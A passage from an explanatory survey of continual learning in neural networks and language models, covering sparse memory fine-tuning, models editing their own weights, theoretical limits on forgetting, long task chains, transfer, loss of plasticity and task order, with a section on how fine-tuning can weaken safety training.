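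A slot's score is its share of the lookups in a new text multiplied by log((N + 1)/(n + 1)). N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, set to 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 2% of the lookups but appears in 990 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1001/991), or 0.0002. Another slot accounts for 0.5% of the lookups but appears in only 9 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.005 × log(1001/10), or 0.023, over a hundred times higher. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores and freezes the rest of the model.

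In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with at most 500 slots changing at each step. Lin and colleagues measured its earlier abilities on tests unrelated to those facts. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a test of general knowledge, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods. It also forgot less with this method when it learned from 1,824 pieces of Wikipedia articles.

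These percentages are relative to a low starting point, because the ordinary version of this small model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions. Part of sparse fine-tuning's advantage also came from its training algorithm, which was simpler than the one used for the other methods. When all the methods used the same algorithm, sparse fine-tuning still forgot less, but its advantage was smaller.

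The method protects general knowledge better than recently learned facts. The comparison text is a fixed sample of the kind used in pretraining, so slots that store general knowledge get low scores and don't change. A fact learned yesterday isn't in that sample, so the model may overwrite its slots when it learns later facts. With 1,000 facts and a million slots, this may be too rare to matter. But in the examples Lin and colleagues give, the model needed to train 25 to 100 slots to answer a question correctly. If every fact needed that many slots to itself, the memory would hold only 10,000 to 40,000 facts. Facts can share slots, so the real limit is probably higher, but a model that learned for years could reach it. Adding the new facts to the comparison sample might help, but it would leave fewer slots free to change.

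The memory layer also has to be part of the model. Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with one, whereas *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing models. In its tests on trivia and factual questions, sparse updates again led to quick learning with little forgetting. Full fine-tuning resulted in little learning and badly damaged performance on school mathematics. A new slot-scoring method based on KL divergence preserved more old knowledge when the new material gave only a weak signal.

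In all these experiments, the models learned facts, which an agent could look up in its notes instead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and see the real goal as learning skills such as coding and reasoning, for which looking things up is less useful. A skill may not fit into a few hundred slots as easily as a trivia fact does.

### Models that edit their own weights

The most direct way to make what a model works out in context last is to let the model edit its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems and could read and change its weights with Python code. It could also run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect the numbers passing between its layers. The software blocked gradients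 and every form of training.

In the model's analysis, nearly all of its finished answers were right, but it often ran out of space before finishing, so its edits aimed to reduce unfinished answers. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 layers, which, according to the model's explanation, makes the influence of earlier text fade faster. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the share of unfinished answers fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from using knowledge the model already had rather than from learning new mathematics.

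Smaller models in the same family failed at the task. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits, and the 4-billion-weight model withdrew edits that had ruined its answers. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which it solved none of the problems. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix by comparing the largest value in each matrix with the typical one, and then capped the extreme values. This brought the copy's accuracy on mathematics back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also raised accuracy on six image tests that had played no part in the session from 7.3% to 70.2%, against 84.3% for the undamaged model, which shows that one local fix can restore many abilities.

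However, Fan and colleagues used only mathematics tests to evaluate the edits that improved the healthy model. A change to 48 layers could affect anything the model does, including its use of text from much earlier in a document. These results don't show whether the improved model is still valid on its other tasks.

The sessions did not form a chain either, because each of the eight started from the original weights. The model submitted an edit in three of them, and each edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. Fan and colleagues describe the accuracy of the model in use as only rising, from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3% and finally 63.8%. But the system compared each new edit with the original model, not with the edit it would replace, so the same three edits in the opposite order would have made accuracy fall after the first. Fan and colleagues suggest letting the edited model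 run the next session on itself, which would make each session a transfer step.

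## Whether one model can stay valid on everything

So far, the best methods forget little across at most a few dozen tasks. Researchers disagree about whether a single model could keep learning new tasks indefinitely with so little forgetting.

Some see forgetting as an engineering fault. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable", according to the introduction to Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Others see it as a consequence of limited memory and computing power. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* proves that a learner that must handle any possible sequence of tasks needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. So no fixed-size model can be guaranteed to stay valid on every earlier task in a chain of unlimited length. The proof does not rule out methods that add one adapter per task, since their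 memory grows at that rate.

### The perfect-memory theorem

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, treat each task as a region in the space of possible weight settings, containing every setting that does well enough on the task by whatever standard one chooses. A model that is valid on two tasks must have weights in the overlap of their regions, and each further task can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged. Knoblauch and colleagues call a learner optimal if its weights lie in the overlap of all the regions so far after each task in any sequence it might face.

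The regions are easy to draw for the two-weight network from earlier, which outputs ax + by for an input (x, y). Suppose an error of up to 0.1 is acceptable. The first task, in which (1, 1) should give 1, allows any setting with a + b between 0.9 and 1.1, which is a diagonal strip. The second task, in which (1, 0) should give 0, allows any setting with a between −0.1 and 0.1, which is a vertical strip. The strips overlap in a small parallelogram around a = 0, b = 1. After the first task, the learner has to move from somewhere in the diagonal strip into that parallelogram without seeing the first example again.

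To do this reliably, it has to remember the whole strip. If it remembers only its current weights, (0.5, 0.5), it can't tell that (0, 1) would also solve the first task. Saving a few alternatives isn't enough either, because the next task might need one that it left out. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal learner needs "perfect memory", meaning that it can reconstruct the settings that work on every task so far. If two settings solve exactly the same possible tasks, it only needs to remember one of them.

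A learner can sometimes have perfect memory without storing old examples. In the two-weight network, the condition that a + b lies between 0.9 and 1.1 describes the whole strip. But nobody knows an equally short description of the corresponding region for a network with billions of weights. The proof also assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any setting, or any group of equivalent ones. If all the tasks come from a narrow family, the learner may need to remember much less.

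The other half of the theorem concerns computing time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case would also give a fast method for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An optimal learner always finds a point in the overlap, which is at least as hard as deciding whether two regions overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the regions can be any polytope (a shape with flat sides). They rely on earlier results about intersecting polytopes, and argue that the regions of real neural networks are even harder to intersect.

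Their main example is a linear model with a limit on its errors, whose regions have flat sides like the strips above. It is a weaker example of a hard search than it looks, because a learner that keeps all the limits can use linear programming, a standard method, to quickly find a setting that meets them or show that none exists. Any difficulty must then come from how the learner stores the regions. But for networks with hidden layers, the search is hard in the worst case. Even for a network with three units, it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights fit a given set of examples.

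Yet people successfully train networks with billions of weights, because their data is nothing like the worst case. Similarly, the theorem rules out a fast method that succeeds on every possible chain (unless all those other hard problems have fast solutions too), but one could still succeed on the chains that people need. A fast method could also come close to the best solution. Many NP-hard problems have such methods with proven guarantees, and Knoblauch and colleagues remark that nobody had yet tried to derive one for continual learning.

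They also use the theorem to explain why replay tends to beat penalties. Stored examples let the learner roughly reconstruct the old region, whatever its shape. A penalty such as EWC assumes a particular shape around the old weights, and this assumption becomes less accurate as tasks accumulate.

### The Ideal Continual Learner

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, ask what becomes possible if at least one setting of the weights is best for every task. Their learner starts with the set of all possible settings, K(0), and narrows it down at each step:

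K(t) = the settings in K(t − 1) with the lowest loss on task t

In the two-weight network, K(1) is the line a + b = 1, and K(2) is the single point (0, 1). As long as a shared best setting exists, this learner never forgets, because it rules out any setting that is worse on an earlier task. Assuming that such a setting exists also avoids the hard problem in Knoblauch and colleagues' proof, which is finding out whether the regions overlap. Joint training on all the tasks would end with the same set.

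Peng and colleagues show that the ideal learner needs perfect memory, meaning that it must store the whole set K(t) or something equivalent, such as all the old data. For linear models, it can store K(t) compactly as one solution and a list of the directions in which the weights can still move without harming old tasks. This list never gets longer. For deep networks, they say that the ideal learner is "not realizable" at present, because it would have to find every best setting of the weights, not just one.

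If no shared setting exists, the ideal learner stays valid on the first task but never learns the second. Suppose the second task requires (1, 1) to give 2 instead of 1. The lines a + b = 1 and a + b = 2 never meet, so the learner stays on the first line. Peng and colleagues call such a learner "obsessed with the past". Plain fine-tuning would move to the second line and lose the old answer. More memory would not help, because no function can give two different answers to the same input.

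Peng and colleagues also prove that if one setting of the weights is best for every task, a model trained on stored examples and new data together gets close to the lowest possible total error. The gap shrinks as the number of stored examples grows. But this guarantee is useful only when each task has far more than n log n examples, where n is the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, n log n is about 14 million. Replay often works with a few hundred examples per task, so this theorem does not explain its success.

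### How the angle between tasks affects forgetting

Ordinary training can fail to find a solution shared by all tasks even when one exists. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), Evron, Moroshko and colleagues calculated how much a linear model forgets when it learns tasks one after another with no protection against forgetting. They assumed that some setting of the weights solves all the tasks perfectly and that each task has many solutions. Training on a task then moves the weights to the nearest setting that solves it, which is a projection onto that task's set of solutions.

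With two weights and one example per task, each set of solutions is a line. The two lines cross at the shared solution, at an angle θ. Suppose that after learning the first task, the weights are on the first line at a distance of 1 from the crossing:

1. Training on the second task moves the weights straight to the nearest point on the second line. Their distance from the crossing is now cos θ.
2. The distance from this new point to the first line is cos θ · sin θ.
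3. If the inputs have length 1, this distance is the model's error on the first task. The squared error is therefore sin²θ cos²θ.

If the model then goes on alternating between the two tasks, each further step multiplies the squared error by cos²θ. The table gives the squared error on the first task just after training on the second:

| Angle between the tasks | After learning each task once | After five rounds of both |
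|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| 30° | 0.188 | 0.019 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| 60° | 0.188 | below 0.001 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

Evron and colleagues' own figures are half as large, because they average over both tasks and the error on the second is zero.

At 0° the tasks have the same solutions, so the second task changes nothing. At 90° they are unrelated, and the nearest solution to the second task also solves the first. Forgetting is worst at 45°, where the tasks are related enough to interfere but don't have the same solutions. The earlier two-weight network, which lost half of its first answer, is an example. The 90° case fits the study of robot models, in which updates for different tasks barely overlapped in the large network and forgetting was slight.

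Repeating the tasks reduces the error in every case, but slowly when the tasks are very similar, because each step then moves the weights only slightly towards the shared solution. Gradual change can therefore cause a large error on early tasks in a long chain. Suppose each new task's line is turned by 1° from the one before. After 90 steps, the last line is at a right angle to the first, but the weights are still at a distance of 0.986 from the shared solution, because each step has brought them only 0.015% closer. The squared error on the first task is then 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, whereas a single turn of 90° would have left no error.

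Evron and colleagues prove that the average error over all earlier tasks can also get arbitrarily close to the maximum if the chain is long enough and visits each task only once. If the tasks repeat, in a fixed cycle or at random, forgetting shrinks towards zero. This supports the view that forgetting is an engineering fault, at least for linear models, since a perfect solution exists and training fails to reach it. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models. Other networks also change their inner features as they learn, so the exact figures don't apply to them.

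### Chains of hundreds of tasks

Most experiments stop at around 20 tasks, partly because the usual image collections have too few classes to divide further. For *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (2023), Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues wrote a program that generates unlimited simple two-dimensional shapes. A network learned ten new shapes in each of 500 tasks, with each shape shown in different sizes, positions and orientations. It also had to recognise all earlier shapes without being told which task an image came from.

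The accuracy of EWC, Learning without Forgetting and a third penalty method fell rapidly after only ten tasks. Replay lasted longer, but even with a store of 20,000 images, its accuracy began to fall after a few dozen tasks. By the end there were 5,000 shapes, so the store held about four images of each. Dziadzio and colleagues also tested a method that learns short added inputs, called prompts, for a frozen pretrained model. It scored below 60% on the first task and got worse rapidly over a chain of 100 tasks.

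"Continual Learning as a Chain of Transfer Steps" concludes that all the major types of method break down on long chains. However, its main experiments did not include a network that adds a frozen part for each task, an approach the paper rejects because the network soon becomes impractically large.

Dziadzio and colleagues propose a method that separates what the model has to memorise from what it has to learn. It stores one clean image of each shape and trains a network only to work out how an image has been moved, turned and resized. The system then reverses these changes and looks for the closest stored image. Because the network learns the same thing in every task, it kept improving along the chain. After 200 tasks, they added 1,000 new shapes by storing one image of each, with no further training. The system recognised 93% of images of the new shapes, with all the old shapes still stored.

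This is a good result, but the method depends on unusually helpful data. During training, the network receives the exact position, size and orientation of every shape. Photographs don't come with such labels, and moving and rotating a picture of a dog doesn't turn it into a standard picture of a dog. The method also has to store one more image for each new class.

Later experiments on photographs give a more hopeful picture. Lou, Fu and Yu (2026), in *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts*, divided 1,000 classes of photographs into chains of 100 to 301 tasks. Their method, CaRE, starts from a frozen pretrained image model. In each layer it adds a small adapter, a classifier and a router for every task, and then freezes them. For a new image, the system finds the tasks whose classifiers are most certain of their answers. It then uses those tasks'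 routers to choose and blend several adapters. These are the final accuracies over all 1,000 classes, in per cent:

| | 100 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaRE | 68.3 | 67.5 |
| MOS, one adapter per task | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| APER-Adapter, one shared adapter | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| MoAL | 41.6 | 27.0 |
| SEMA | 34.0 | 20.0 |

Both chains cover the same classes, so the main difference between the columns is the number of steps. When that number doubled, the top three methods each lost less than one point, while MoAL and SEMA lost about 14. MoAL had scored close to the others for roughly the first 20 tasks, so a test of the usual length would not have shown that it falls behind later.

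As in shorter chains, choosing the right part was critical. When Lou and colleagues replaced the separate frozen routers and classifiers with a single router that grew with each task, CaRE's final accuracy fell from 68.3% to 44.0%.

Accuracies of 60% to 70% don't show how much the models forgot. Telling 1,000 classes apart is harder than telling ten apart, so accuracy would fall along the chain even if the models forgot nothing. A comparison with joint training, or the full accuracy matrix, would separate forgetting from the added difficulty.

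*One Adapter, Many Tasks* (Fu, Lou and Yu, 2026) introduces FACET, which trains a single adapter throughout the chain instead of a separate one for each task. The adapter processes each image differently depending on which task the image seems to belong to. To limit forgetting, FACET runs new images through the adapter as if they belonged to an old task and penalises any change from the previous version's output. On the chain of 200 tasks, FACET finished 6.8 points above TUNA, which keeps an adapter for every task. FACET's reported leads over other methods imply a final accuracy of about 66%, slightly below CaRE's.

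However, FACET shares less across tasks than its name suggests, because the part that changes the adapter's processing has a separate set of numbers for each task. Developers have to reserve space for these numbers in advance, so the results don't yet show that a model of truly fixed size can handle hundreds of tasks.

Models have done less well on long chains of tasks outside image recognition. In *Task-Core Memory Management and Consolidation for Long-term Continual Learning* (2025), a model had almost completely forgotten its earlier tasks after fine-tuning on the 17th. In *MEAL* (2025), which tests groups of agents trained by reinforcement learning, performance declined gradually over 100 tasks.

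The result depends on which tasks a model learns as well as how many. The benchmark in *CLDyB* (2025) searches for task sequences on which current methods perform poorly. On average, the methods did consistently worse on these than on random sequences, including in a chain of 40 tasks. The order of tasks also matters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning*, developed a way to choose a good order, which led to higher accuracy than a random one. Ten tasks can come in more than 3.6 million orders, and most studies test only a few. A model that stays valid in one order may not stay valid in another, and people may not be able to choose the order outside the laboratory.

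### Whether a model should stay valid on everything

A model can store only a finite amount of information. One with 7 billion 16-bit weights, for example, can hold at most 14 gigabytes, however well it learns. If tasks have a lot in common, the model can store their shared structure once, so it may handle a great many of them. But if each task brings new facts that can't be worked out from the old ones, the model will eventually run out of room.

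Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further with their "big world hypothesis". As Sequoia Capital summarises it, the world is far more complex than any agent, so the agent's approximations need continuous updating. If they are right, an agent should use its limited capacity for what matters in its present situation rather than aim to stay valid on everything. It would sometimes do better to forget old knowledge and relearn it when needed.

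This is compatible with Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is curable. A cure would stop a model from suddenly losing things it still needs and has the capacity to keep, as happens in the linear example, but it would not give the model unlimited capacity. The algorithm behind the claim, continual backprop, is better known as a remedy for loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn.

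The joint training results showed that capacity was not the main problem in many of the experiments so far, so the big world hypothesis describes the long-term limit better than it describes most failures to date.

Some old answers should also change because the world has changed. Hou and colleagues describe earlier work that treats updating a language model as replacing outdated facts while keeping those that don't change over time. A model should still name Paris as the capital of France, but it should no longer name a former prime minister as the current one. If an old test still counts the former prime minister as correct, a model that learns the new fact will appear to have forgotten something, and a model that doesn't learn it will appear fully valid. The outdated prices in Continual Learning Bench create the same problem for agents that keep notes.

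This is the same conflict as the one between the parallel lines, where one input needed two different answers. Adding a date to the question removes the conflict, because "Who was prime minister in 2020?" and "Who is prime minister now?" are different inputs. The answer to the first can stay valid permanently, and only the answer to the second needs updating. To check whether a model is still valid, developers therefore have to review the old tests as well as the model's answers.

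If a model has to give something up, someone has to decide what. Online EWC gradually reduces the influence of old tasks as they age, and small replay stores tend to lose detail about every task alike. Neither method accounts for how much a task matters. A dangerous disease might appear in one of every ten thousand scans given to a medical model, and detecting it could be the skill the model's users most need it to keep.

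### Safety training as the earlier task

Ordinary tasks also rarely exercise the skills that language models learn in safety training, such as refusing dangerous requests. Developers usually do this training towards the end of the chain of training stages. A company may then fine-tune the model to summarise contracts, for example, or answer customers' questions. This fine-tuning is another transfer step, and it can damage the model's performance on earlier tasks, which now include safety training.

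Training can cause this damage even when the data is harmless. According to Hou and colleagues, experiments showed that training a model on the TRACE benchmark's sequence of ordinary tasks weakened its safety behaviour, as well as its general ability and its ability to follow instructions. The company in the example might never notice, because it would naturally test whether the model had become better at summarising contracts, and the model could pass that test while refusing fewer dangerous requests.

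Researchers can miss the problem too, because none of the six general tests in the studies of gentle fine-tuning measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. On-policy training and Deletion Tuning did well on those tests, but the results don't show how well either method preserves safety training.

Some of the loss may be easy to reverse. Hou and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues on "spurious forgetting", in which a model still has the underlying knowledge but no longer applies it to the task as it was trained to. Freezing the model's lowest layers largely prevented this kind of loss. If safety behaviour fails in the same way, freezing those layers should help preserve it. Mixing examples from the original safety training into the new data is another reasonable precaution, since this kind of replay protects other skills. But neither precaution makes it safe to skip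 testing, and even a reversible loss puts users at risk until someone finds it.

Testing also has limits. If testers send a fine-tuned model 300 dangerous requests, a model that complies with 1% of such requests still has about a one in twenty chance of refusing them all. Among a million similar requests, it would comply with about 10,000. The test also covers only the kinds of requests the testers thought of, and fine-tuning may have changed the model's behaviour in other languages or in long conversations. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so testers need to include harmless requests as well. They also need to repeat the tests after every later fine-tuning step, because a model that passed after one step may fail after the next.

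## Whether a chain gains ability or only avoids loss

A model can stay valid on every earlier task without getting better at learning new ones. Suppose a company trains a separate adapter for each of 100 equally hard tasks, always starting from the same frozen model. The system retains every task, but if the first takes 1,000 examples to learn, so does the hundredth, because it uses nothing learned from the other 99. A chain gains ability only if learning earlier tasks makes later ones easier to learn (forward transfer) or learning later tasks improves performance on earlier ones (backward transfer).

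### Continual World

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark whose main goal is forward transfer. A simulated robot arm learns ten tasks one after another by reinforcement learning, including hammering, closing a tap and putting an object on a shelf, then goes through the same ten again. Each task gets a million steps of practice. The arm never changes, and the network always receives the positions of the gripper and the objects in the same format, so the network has a good opportunity to reuse what it learned.

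To measure transfer, they compare each job's learning curve with that of a fresh network. If A is the network's average success rate over the whole of its training on a job, and B is the same average for a fresh network, forward transfer is

(A − B) / (1 − B)

If the fresh network averages 0.6 and the one in the chain averages 0.8, forward transfer is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. If the one in the chain averages only 0.4, forward transfer is −0.5, so its earlier training made it learn more slowly. These are the averages over all 20 steps:

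| | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Replay of all old data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

EWC and the equal penalty almost stopped forgetting, but the network then learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh network. Plain fine-tuning transferred best but forgot nearly everything. PackNet, which freezes each task's weights and trains the spare ones, forgot nothing and transferred about as well as fine-tuning, so a chain doesn't have to give up transfer to keep old skills. PackNet also beat joint training, which reached 0.65 at best, but it had to know the number of tasks in advance and which task it was doing.

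Even 0.20 is a modest result. Wołczyk and colleagues also fine-tuned networks from each job to each other job. Based on those results, a chain that always learned as well as it could from the best single earlier job would score 0.46, and one that combined several jobs could score higher. Transfer also fell on the second pass, from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet, although the network had already trained on all of those jobs.

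Shorter sequences showed how forgetting can reduce transfer. When job A was good preparation for job C, learning an unhelpful job B in between reduced the benefit, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting. Some of the shortfall is specific to reinforcement learning, because the agent emptied its store of experience at each change of job and started exploring with random movements. This sometimes led to poor transfer even when the new job was the same as the old one.

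### Whether remembering helps later learning

A strong penalty slows learning on a new task, however useful the network's features are. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* that the negative scores for penalties mix up how useful those features are with how much the training method lets the network change. The scores could therefore be negative even if remembering old tasks doesn't make new ones harder to learn.

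To measure the features alone, they freeze the network after each task and train a temporary linear classifier on a few images from the next task, as few as five per class. They record the classifier's accuracy, discard the classifier and continue the chain as usual. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, networks that had forgotten less had higher accuracy on this test, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 across methods and runs. The correlation was above 0.5 on most of the other image collections but only 0.3 to 0.4 on one, for networks that started from random weights.

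These results are compatible with those from Continual World. A network trained with EWC may have useful features and still learn slowly because the penalty holds its weights in place. Progress and Compress avoids this by learning each new task without a penalty. But the correlation doesn't prove that remembering causes better transfer. The two methods that usually forgot least also trained on all the old data at every step, which could have improved the features in other ways.

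One method seemed to be an exception, since it forgot more of the chain's tasks than some others but transferred better. Chen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which the network had learned in pretraining, and found that the network kept more of that original ability than it did with the other methods. For a pretrained model, the knowledge most useful for new tasks may come from pretraining.

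### Forgetting the pretraining

Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer without Forgetting*, found that a chain can quickly erase knowledge from pretraining. They pretrained a network on a small version of ImageNet and then taught it CIFAR-100 in steps, with replay. As the chain went on, the network's features became less and less useful for telling the pretraining images apart. They argue that only the first task gets the full benefit of pretraining, because each later task starts from a network that has moved further from its pretrained state.

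The method, TwF, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network, which it needs only during training. Each image goes through both networks, and an added loss pulls the working network's inner layers towards those of the copy. Matching the copy everywhere would prevent new learning, so a small trainable module selects which parts of each layer to match. TwF also replays stored images along with the outputs the network originally gave for them.

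With 500 stored images and no task identity, TwF finished at 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100. DER++, which uses the same kind of replay but no frozen copy, finished at 43.7%, and joint training reached 75.2%. Without any stored images, TwF reached 49.7%, while online EWC reached 11%. The frozen copy helped even when the pretraining images showed house numbers, which have little in common with CIFAR-100.

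The published figures suggest that TwF mostly helped the network remember earlier tasks and did little to help it learn new ones. When the network was given the task, TwF finished at 89.8% accuracy and DER++ at 73.9%. Adding back what each method forgot gives both an average peak of about 92% per task. Joint training reached only 93.4%, though, so there was little room to learn the tasks better. Good pretrained features would probably help more on a task with only a few examples.

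### Loss of plasticity

In very long chains, a network can gradually lose the ability to learn at all. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this with thousands of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Each task in their Continual ImageNet was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. Since the pairs are equally hard on average, falling accuracy on new tasks means the network is getting worse at learning.

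On early tasks, the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. With some settings, accuracy rose at first and collapsed later, so an experiment that stopped after 20 tasks could have shown improvement.

Keeping all the old data did not prevent the problem. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and trained a network on all the classes added so far. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch at each stage, so its earlier training helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. This supports retraining from scratch when new data arrives.

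They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk while the floor's friction changed every two million steps. A standard reinforcement learning method did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, the robot's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot failed every attempt. Even when the task stays the same, a reinforcement learning agent's data changes as its behaviour changes.

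Three things happened inside the networks as they lost plasticity:

- **Units died.** A common type of unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If its weights shift so far that the sum is negative for every example, its output is always zero. A small change to its weights then has no effect on the loss, so training stops changing them. Over 800 tasks with shuffled digits, up to 25% of units died. With Adam, a very widely used training algorithm, the figure was about 60%.
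- **Weights grew.** Large weights often make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows training.
- **Units became redundant.** When many units respond in nearly the same way, a new task has fewer distinct features to start from.

Redundancy can be measured by the effective rank of a layer:

effective rank = exp( −Σ p(k) · log p(k) )

Here p(k) is the share of the layer's activity that lies along its k-th independent direction. If the activity is spread evenly over four directions, each share is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.2.

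These three changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse without noticeably worsening any of the three.

### Continual backpropagation

A new network has small random weights and varied, active units. Dohare and colleagues designed continual backpropagation to keep some of these properties. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating how each weight affects the loss, and their version adds occasional resets:

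1. At every step, the algorithm updates a usefulness score for each hidden unit, u_new = 0.99 · u_old + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights.
2. From time to time, it picks the unit with the lowest score in each layer. It leaves out units it has reset recently, which need time to become useful.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network until training finds a use for it.

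The algorithm rarely resets units. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it replaced 0.001% of the units per step, or about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

The method eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and gave the best results on Continual ImageNet. For the walking robot, it also needed a slight penalty on large weights. Such a penalty alone kept a network improving over at least 5,000 tasks on Continual ImageNet, but it did not fully prevent the loss of plasticity on shuffled digits.

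None of this shows that the network stays valid on earlier tasks. The experiments either kept all the old data or measured only how well the network learned the current task. Resets might increase forgetting, because the score depends almost entirely on recent activity. Activity from 1,000 steps ago has less than a ten-thousandth of its original weight in the score. A unit used only for an old task would soon get a low score, and the algorithm could then erase it. Replaying old examples would help protect such units by keeping them active.

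### Plasticity in large language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

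Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but larger ones held out longer and benefited more from the other languages first. The smallest two declined after the first cycle, while the largest improved by more than 1.5% before its decline began. The number of training steps in the chain, T, before the decline roughly followed

T = 0.000013 · P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights. A model ten times larger therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long. The formula predicts a decline after 360 steps, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion weights, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together, so abrupt changes of task aren't necessary.

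The predictions for large models are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the model sizes tested. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, well past the predicted point, yet several studies described earlier taught new tasks to its close relative, Llama 3.1 8B. If such models have lost plasticity, the loss must be small enough to leave them useful.

Some evidence of harm comes from real models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on instructions, it was up to 3% worse at following them and also did worse on reasoning and general questions. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

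The cause may be fragility as much as an inability to learn. In small models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage after longer pretraining. Fine-tuning by a fixed amount also made longer-trained models lose more of their earlier knowledge. Smaller updates would limit the damage but could also limit what the model learns.

Some remedies resemble those for smaller networks. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that pulling weights more strongly towards zero during pretraining made models gain more from later fine-tuning. Some models that were worse after pretraining were better after fine-tuning, so developers who judge settings by the pretraining score alone may choose badly. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), raising the effective learning rate again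 can restore much of a network's early ability to learn new features. Resetting all the weights is too drastic for language models. In tests reported in *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a gentler reset, the knowledge erased by a complete reset outweighed the gain in plasticity.

In short chains, loss of the ability to learn new tasks seems to be a minor problem. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models on school mathematics, then programming, then general questions. The later tasks became only slightly harder to learn. Developers who adapt a large model a few times have more reason to worry about forgetting, while a model that trains continuously for years could face both problems.

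### The order of tasks

The order of tasks can change the result as much as the choice of method. Tang, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the eight TRACE tasks, using one adapter for each group of four. With the groups fixed, they compared two random orders within each group with an order chosen by their method:

| | First random order | Second random order | Chosen order |
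|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Group 2 | 25.9 | 27.8 | 33.9 |

Order hardly mattered in group 1, but in group 2 it made a difference of 6 to 8 points. A single adapter with a hand-picked order scored 42.1 over all eight tasks, better than the 40.8 scored by two adapters with well-chosen groups but a random order. However, two random orders are a small sample, since four tasks can be ordered in 24 ways.

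To choose the groups and orders, Tang and colleagues estimate how compatible two tasks are from the weight changes each requires and from features such as answer length. They place compatible tasks next to each other, prefer to put complex tasks early, and avoid ending with a task likely to disrupt the others.

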